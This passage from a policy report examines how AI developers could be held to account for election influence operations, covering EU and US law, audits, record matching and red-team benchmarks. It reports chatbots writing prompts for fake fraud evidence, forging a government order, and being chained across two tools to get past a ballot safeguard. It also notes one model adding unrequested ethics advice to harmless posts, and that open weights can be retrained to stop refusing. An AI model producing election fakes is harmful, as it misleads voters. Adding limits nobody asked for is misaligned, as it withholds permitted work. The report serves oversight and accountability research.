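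The duty to report serious incidents is of limited use for elections. It applies when a model's involvement has led, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A covert campaign would normally have to fit the last category, which the Code gives developers 15 days to report. The developer would first have to conclude that its model had led to the breach, but it can rarely trace the effects that far, so it could reasonably decide that none of its cases qualified. Threat reports about influence operations therefore remain largely voluntary, even for developers that have signed the Code.

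#### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can do

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese covert operators have reportedly tried Chinese models. The AI Act still applies to any of these companies that offers a sufficiently large model in the EU.

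The Act has allowed the Commission to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Marking what AI produces

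Article 50 of the AI Act applies to far more companies, because it has no size threshold. A company that offers a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. The mark has to be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, which matters a great deal for short texts. The article also exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote.

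The marking duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators had agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December. That deadline has only just passed, and most of the public posts that researchers have studied date from before it.

Article 50 also requires those who use AI to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Covert operators won't comply, so only the developer's mark is of much use against influence operations, and only if it survives editing.

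Article 50 doesn't require a developer to search for the marks on its model's output or report how often they appear in election posts. A developer could mark everything its model writes and still not know what share of those posts the model wrote.

### American law

American state laws focus mainly on the people who make or spread deceptive content. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no measurable effect of these laws on candidates' overall use of AI.

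Texas passed one of the first laws against election deepfakes in 2019. The law made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The video about Talarico appeared two weeks before polling day, so it seems to be the kind legislators had in mind. But Texas is unlikely to be able to prosecute Storm-1516, which is a Russian group, and the law requires nothing of the company whose model generated the video. The company doesn't have to look for the prompt, keep it or tell anyone about it.

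These laws also have constitutional problems. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because their broad scope could discourage protected speech such as parody and satire. They also note that "misleading" is hard to define objectively and apolitically. A law requiring developers to keep records of covert operations might be easier to defend because it wouldn't ban speech, but it would raise questions about the privacy of political conversations.

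California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make watermarking and records of origin available, and large providers must offer the public a free tool for detecting their own systems' output. The law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would help identify a fake AI-generated video but not a batch of AI-written comments.

#### Catastrophes only

California's other main AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (signed in September 2025), is more like the EU's Code. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, describe their assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

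The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An influence operation meets almost none of these criteria, because it injures nobody physically and destroys no property, and diffuse harm by definition does not come from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also mainly covers mass casualties and very large financial losses.

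A developer in California could therefore publish a thorough plan for every risk the law covers and leave out elections. The ban on misleading statements has the same limit, so it would not apply if the developer falsely claimed that its model had played no part in an influence operation.

Advertising law might require developers to have evidence for some claims about their models' effects on society. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective advertising claims before they make them. If a developer told customers that its model had a negligible effect on elections, the agency could ask for the basis of that claim. It would first have to establish that the claim was likely to influence customers' decisions, and it is unclear whether a statement in a safety report would meet that test. A developer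 could also avoid the requirement by making only vague claims, or none.

### What each law would accept

| Law | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | That they have assessed risks to elections and acted on them | The Commission and an auditor, and later the public | A diligent assessment, with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
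| AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Why the remaining risk of harmful manipulation is acceptable | The AI Office | The developer's own criteria, which the AI Office can challenge |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Companies that offer generative AI | That software can detect the output as AI-made | Regulators | As reliable as is technically feasible |
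| State deepfake laws | Usually whoever makes or spreads the content | A disclaimer, where the law allows the content at all | The audience, and a court in a dispute | Varies by state |
| California's frontier law | Large developers of the most capable models | A plan for catastrophic risks, and reports of critical incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | Mostly the developer's own published plan |

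No law in the table requires developers to prove that a model caused no harm, or even to establish an upper bound on the harm. The two EU regimes come closest to requiring developers to produce evidence. They require developers to investigate and record their findings, and under the Digital Services Act a poor investigation can itself be an offence. By contrast, the burden-shifting rules in liability law apply only once somebody has an injury to sue over.

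The legal term with the most potential to require such proof is "effective", which the Digital Services Act uses in its requirement for safeguards. A developer can call a safeguard reasonable by pointing to what other companies do, but to show that it is effective, the developer has to compare measurements from before and after it was introduced, or with and without it. Suppose two companies each report that they closed the accounts behind five influence operations, but only the second has tested how well its investigators find such operations, and it admits that it can't rule out several dozen more. The second company's report looks worse even though its evidence is better.

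Both reports might pass under the Act as it stands. The Commission could reject the first on the reasoning it applied to Temu, because a company that has never tested its investigators has little specific evidence about what they miss. But if the Commission criticised the second company for admitting to several dozen possible operations, other developers would learn not to test their investigators.

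## How could outsiders check a developer's claim?

A developer that tests its own investigators and publishes a poor result will look worse than one that never ran the test. Outsiders can check only evidence that exists, so they have to start with the developer's reasons for not collecting evidence.

### Reasons not to look

Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, synthetic compounds now called forever chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. They later found evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, recounts how the company suppressed these findings while the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Public research took decades to catch up.

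DuPont had at least done the studies, which left records that lawyers could later demand. An AI developer that suspects its investigators miss most influence operations can avoid creating such a record by never measuring their detection rate. It can then truthfully say that it knows of no serious problem.

A regulator could make it less risky for developers to look for harms by promising not to punish them for what they report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation authority generally waives the penalty. An AI regulator could similarly waive penalties for a low detection rate, but still punish a developer that fails to improve it within, say, six months. Even so, a company might report hundreds of trivial problems to gain protection for one serious one. And if an influence operation used the model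 to smear a candidate, the candidate might never see the developer held to account.

Another remedy is to require a minimum amount of searching, so that no developer can look better by searching less. For example, a rule might require every large developer to review 3,000 randomly chosen accounts before a national election and let outsiders stage 20 test operations. If each review took 20 minutes, the accounts would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of work for one person. That expense would be minor for OpenAI but noticeable for a company with ten employees. Reviewers would also read the private conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and many companies would treat the minimum as the most they needed to do.

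### Measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it

Even a developer that searches hard may choose its methods to suit the answer it wants. American regulators ran into this problem in the 1970s, when agencies using different assumptions drew very different estimates of chemical risks from the same studies. Congress and the FDA turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose 1983 report became known as the Red Book. It separated risk assessment (estimating how large a harm is and how certain that estimate is) from risk management (deciding what to do about the harm). The report warned that without this separation, officials would tailor assessments to their policies and then present the policies as science.

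The Red Book divided risk assessment into four stages, which also suit a developer's claim about elections.

| Stage | For a chemical | For covert posts by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause this harm at all? | Can such posts change anyone's opinion? |
| Dose-response | How does the harm grow with the dose? | How does the effect grow with the number of posts a person reads? |
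| Exposure assessment | How much do people take in? | How many voters see the posts, and how often? |
| Risk characterisation | How large is the risk, and how uncertain? | How many votes might have changed, from the lowest plausible figure to the highest? |

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer both estimates the risk of harmful manipulation and sets the criteria for accepting it. Under the Red Book's approach, someone else would set those criteria, such as a regulator that answers to an elected government.

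Even with this separation, the estimates aren't neutral, because they can depend heavily on a single assumption. Suppose researchers find that reading 50 covert posts changes 1 vote in 100, and an operation shows one post each to a million voters. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts read, each post changes 1 vote in 5,000, or 200 votes in all. If people are unaffected until they have read ten posts, the operation changes no votes. No experiment could distinguish the two assumptions at one post per voter, so whoever chooses between them determines the estimate.

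Radiation regulators have argued about the same choice for decades. They have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds some cancer risk. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits instead. According to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence. The essay also describes a memo telling the EPA to stop using its central programme for assessing chemicals and leave assessments to its policy offices. A government can therefore undo the separation between assessment and policy quite easily.

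The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the whole approach because ever more precise measurement could become a permanent excuse for delay. A developer could fund study after study of voters to put off fixing an obvious weakness in its safeguards. Some checks are so easy that nobody needs to wait for the studies before running them.

### Testing the safeguards from outside

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for something it should refuse. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026, with follow-ups in the autumn. The testers posed as believers in election conspiracies and asked six popular chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected the false claims, even under pressure, but half the responses contained an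 inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to the Brennan Center's report, which Hendrix quotes.

The testers then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them, with the explanation that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Every image, video and audio tool in the study produced some convincing fakes, including a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and a picture of an invented raid on a registration drive.

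California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August, requires a digital label in AI-generated images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots did not check for this label. Most could not tell that the images were AI-generated, even when they had made the images themselves.

Repeating the tests showed that results can go out of date within months. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six image generators in October and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT had begun answering requests for fake evidence with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make it in April.

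The most useful finding for judging a developer's share of a harm came from using two companies' tools together, which exposed a problem that testing either tool alone would have missed. The testers asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, and it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. Runway could truthfully say that it had not made the fake, and Google that Gemini had changed only one detail.

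Other testers focused on what chatbots tell voters. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that none of the chatbots it tested affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of the claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results did worse.

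These results seem to conflict with what happened in October, when Gemini and Copilot repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Timing probably explains the difference. The Brennan Center tested old and familiar themes, and NPR published its results in late August, so fact-checkers had had weeks or months to respond to most of the stories it tested, whereas the Talarico video was a day old. A developer that cited the summer tests as evidence about the final week of a campaign would be relying on answers to much easier questions.

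#### InfoOps Bench

Influence operations use models mainly to write, and InfoOps Bench, a test by Quelle and colleagues, measures how readily models write for them. Software collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts the claims they promote. An AI model scores how harmful each claim would be if many people wrongly believed it. The benchmark keeps the most harmful claims, drops those that a fact-check finds true, and draws 50 new ones each week.

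Each model gets four requests to promote each claim, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to one that asks the model to play a news influencer. None of the requests mentions propaganda or the claim's source. Another AI model then judges whether the answer repeats the claim at full strength, makes it worse, softens it or leaves it out. Its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time.

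The table shows how often some of the 17 models promoted a claim at full strength or made it worse. For comparison, it includes their results on 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden having joined NATO.

| Model | Developer | State propaganda promoted | Harmless facts promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 13.2% | 70% |
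| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 61.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 63.8% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 78.3% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 90.7% | 96% |

The last column is a check against rewarding a model that simply avoids politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the best score on propaganda, partly because it adds unrequested advice about journalistic ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counts as softening them. Some of Kimi K3's apparent caution is censorship. It promoted only 24% of a set of well-founded claims critical of China, and its developer's filter blocked many of those requests before they reached the model.

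The plain request worked best overall, so operators may not need elaborate tricks. The tests were all in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. Scores also change with each release. Claude Opus 5 promoted 13.2% of the propaganda, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, so a developer can't assume a good result will hold for its next model.

#### Why willingness isn't harm

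Quelle and colleagues state that they measure a model's propensity for use in a state campaign, not its effect on anyone's beliefs. A model that ranks worse on propensity could have less effect if operators use it less. For example, suppose covert operators send 100 requests a day to a model that fulfills 90% of them, and 10,000 a day to a more popular model that fulfills 10%. The first model would write 90 posts a day and the second would write 1,000. Outsiders would need the developers' records to find out how many requests each model received, and the platforms' records to find out whether anyone read the posts.

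Testers also score each request separately, while a determined operator rephrases a request that fails. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time. But a developer might notice fifty similar requests from one account and close the account, and testing single requests doesn't measure that safeguard. The score could therefore understate or overstate how dangerous the model is in use.

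Outside tests are best for checking specific statements about safeguards. If a developer falsely says its model refuses to forge government documents, a tester can disprove this in an afternoon. A developer could obstruct such tests by banning testers for breaking its terms of use, so promising not to would make its claims more credible.

### Auditing the records

An auditor inside the company can check whether its records are complete and whether its methods work. To check completeness, the auditor can compare the logs with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as billing. If the company charged customers for 10 billion words of output in October but its logs contain only 9 billion, every figure it publishes from those logs omits a tenth of that output.

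To check the method, the auditor should draw its own sample. Suppose the developer's staff reviewed 3,000 suspicious accounts and cleared 2,480. The auditor re-examines a random 200 of the cleared accounts and judges that four are covert. That 2% rate suggests that the staff wrongly cleared about 50 accounts in total. The auditor should also confirm that the developer fixed its definitions before seeing the results, and look for internal test results that the developer left out of its report. A planted operation can then test the whole process.

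An audit of this kind can check a developer's claims against its own files. If a developer says that it found nine operations but its files list thirty, an auditor will find the discrepancy. The audit cannot recover logs that the developer never kept, or show what happened to a text after a user copied it.

The EU's experience with large platforms suggests that audits often stop short of this. Under the Digital Services Act, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the company met its duties. For elections, the auditor judges whether the company assessed the risk diligently and took reasonable measures. A platform with well-documented procedures could earn a good opinion even if nobody had measured how many influence operations those procedures miss. Large accounting firms have done much of the work, and they know how to check that a company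 followed a procedure but have less experience judging whether the procedure catches covert propagandists.

Researchers' criticisms of the platforms' risk assessments also apply to the audits. An auditor who starts from the company's assessment may never examine a risk that the company left out. If nobody can measure a safeguard's effect, the auditor also has no result to verify.

Romania provides a discouraging example, since the published list of evidence behind the Commission's case against TikTok doesn't mention an audit.

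The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to please the company to keep it as a client. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a charge on the industry.

### Joining both ends of the chain

The developer has records of what its model wrote, and the distribution platform has records of what people posted and how many times others viewed it. Measuring how often people viewed the model's output requires comparing the two sets of records. The companies need a way to find matches without revealing the rest, because sending each other everything would expose millions of private conversations.

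One way to check a claim is to compare hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from text. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can turn the code back into the text. If the developer and the platform both hash their records, an independent body can look for codes that appear on both lists without reading the records.

Changing a single letter changes the whole code, so the companies would have to hash short overlapping runs of words instead of complete posts. The sentence "Our minister has kept electricity bills low for every family" contains six runs of five words and eight runs of three words. If an operator replaces "low" with "down", two of the five-word runs and five of the three-word runs stay the same. Shorter runs therefore catch more edited posts, but they also produce more accidental matches between people who used the same phrase.

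Hashing protects short texts poorly, because someone can guess them. Anyone who suspects that a post says "vote for change" can hash those words and look for the resulting code. The two companies can prevent the independent body from doing this by mixing a secret key into every hash and not sharing it. Both companies know the key and could use it to test guesses, so neither may see the other's codes. Cryptographic methods also let two companies calculate the size of their overlap without an independent body. In 2019 Google released free software for this, Private Join and Compute, which can also add up a number attached to each match, such as a post's views.

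In a hypothetical example, a platform has 50 million election posts from one month, and 40,000 of them (0.08%) match text from a developer's model. To test the matching software, the two companies add 500 texts that they know the model wrote, edited as operators would edit them, and the software finds 400. Correcting for this 80% detection rate raises the estimate to about 50,000 posts, or 0.1%.

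Most of those posts may be honest. The joined records are more informative when each company also marks the accounts it has already closed for covert activity.

| Matching posts | The platform removed the account as fake | The platform left the account up |
|---|---|---|
| The developer banned the user | 1,500 | 500 |
| The developer took no action | 2,500 | 35,500 |

The platform removed the accounts behind 4,000 of these posts, and the developer had caught the users behind only 1,500 of them, or 37.5%. That is a rough detection rate based on real operations instead of staged ones. The comparison can also show what the platform missed, since it left up the accounts behind 500 posts by users whom the developer had banned. Neither company could have calculated these figures alone. But the 35,500 posts that neither company acted on may include operations that both missed, and the platform may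 have removed some honest accounts.

Hash matching also can't find text that someone has translated or thoroughly rewritten. Approved researchers could look for such text in a secure facility, where the companies would copy a limited set of records to computers with no internet connection. The researchers could read doubtful matches, compare translations and judge whether several accounts were working together. Staff would check every result before it left the building. National statistics offices use similar arrangements for tax and health records. X is already subject to EU rules on data access, and ChatGPT is due to be from January 2027. How much that helps depends on whether the rules cover all of ChatGPT or only its search function.

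Joining records would seriously endanger privacy. A dissident might pay for a chatbot with a card in their own name and use it to polish anonymous criticism of a government. Joined records would connect the criticism to the name, and a government could then demand those records. Even published totals can leak information. If a researcher asks for the number of matching posts with and without one account, the difference reveals whether that account used the model. A safe system would use a sample of records, withhold very small numbers, limit how many questions researchers can ask, and delete the codes afterwards. These precautions are worth taking even though they would make small operations harder to find.

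The joined records would still show only exposure. To connect exposure with opinions, researchers would need volunteers who agreed to share what they had seen and answer surveys, as participants did in Eady and colleagues' study of Russian accounts on Twitter. Because ballots are secret, researchers could not link exposure to the votes people actually cast.

### Who shared information before the 2026 midterms

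Companies have never combined their records on this scale, but they do exchange tips, and the American government used to play a large part in this. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered training and free services to election officials. An information-sharing centre connected them with security officials and private companies. An FBI task force on foreign influence briefed social media companies and state and local governments.

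The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes how much of this had gone by July:

- the FBI had closed its task force;
- CISA had lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections;
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had cut about 30% of its staff and scaled back its centre on foreign influence;
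- the State Department had closed the office that coordinated responses to foreign propaganda.

A Washington Post report from early October, quoted in Political Wire's *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn’t Helping* (2026), said that American intelligence was still monitoring schemes by Russia and others, but that the cuts had made them harder to counter. Ten days later, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation was weakening between the federal government and its partners in the states and industry. Money alone might not restore that cooperation. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that many election officials no longer trust the federal government, and that the people they used to work with have left.

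OpenAI set up a "war room" to monitor its products during the midterm races, aiming to stop its models from acting in a rogue way or users from breaking its terms, according to Parks (2026) in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*. Such monitoring can catch operations, but it relies on records that outsiders can't see. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that researchers who met just before the vote saw a growing need for coordination between election officials, AI companies and civil society.

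The weaker federal role also makes developers' claims harder to check. An intelligence agency may learn of an operation by intercepting messages from its staff, without help from a developer or platform, so the agency's list of operations is valuable for estimating how many the companies missed. The companies' own lists are much less independent of one another, so estimates based on them alone are likely to make detection look better than it is.

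A government is not neutral, however, and may prefer to expose operations that hurt its own side. Ideally, several groups, including state officials and independent researchers, would probably hold separate lists, and an auditor would compare them.

### Small companies and open-weight models

Most of these checks suit a large company with a chatbot, detailed logs and a team of investigators. A small developer may have logs but nobody to search them. It could share an auditor and a set of test operations with other small developers to spread the cost. Exempting small developers would be risky because operators could move to whichever service had the least supervision.

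The developer of an open-weight model has no usage records to audit or match with a platform's records. Hosting companies have some, because many people use open-weight models through them instead of on their own computers. Quelle and colleagues accessed all 17 of their models through one such intermediary, OpenRouter. An auditor could ask the hosts for records, but these would miss the most careful operators, who would run the model themselves.

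| Check | Large developer with a chatbot | Small developer with a chatbot | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of safeguards | Yes, but the developer can change the model at any time | Yes, if anyone bothers to test it | Yes, on a file that never changes |
| Audit of usage records | Yes | Partly, depending on what it keeps | Only through companies that host the model |
| Joining records with a platform's | Yes, if both agree | Possible, but expensive | Only for hosted copies |
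| Searching public posts for the model's text | Yes | Yes, if the auditor has samples of its writing | Yes, except where users have altered the model |

Outside testing is the only check that is in some ways easier for open-weight models. A developer can change a chatbot the day after a test without announcing it, but a downloaded file stays the same, so anyone can repeat the test years later. Copies of Mistral's Ministral models, which promoted around nine in ten of the propaganda claims, will therefore keep doing so. A better score on a refusal test would be less reassuring for an open-weight model, because the test measures only the original version and anyone with the file can retrain it to stop refusing.
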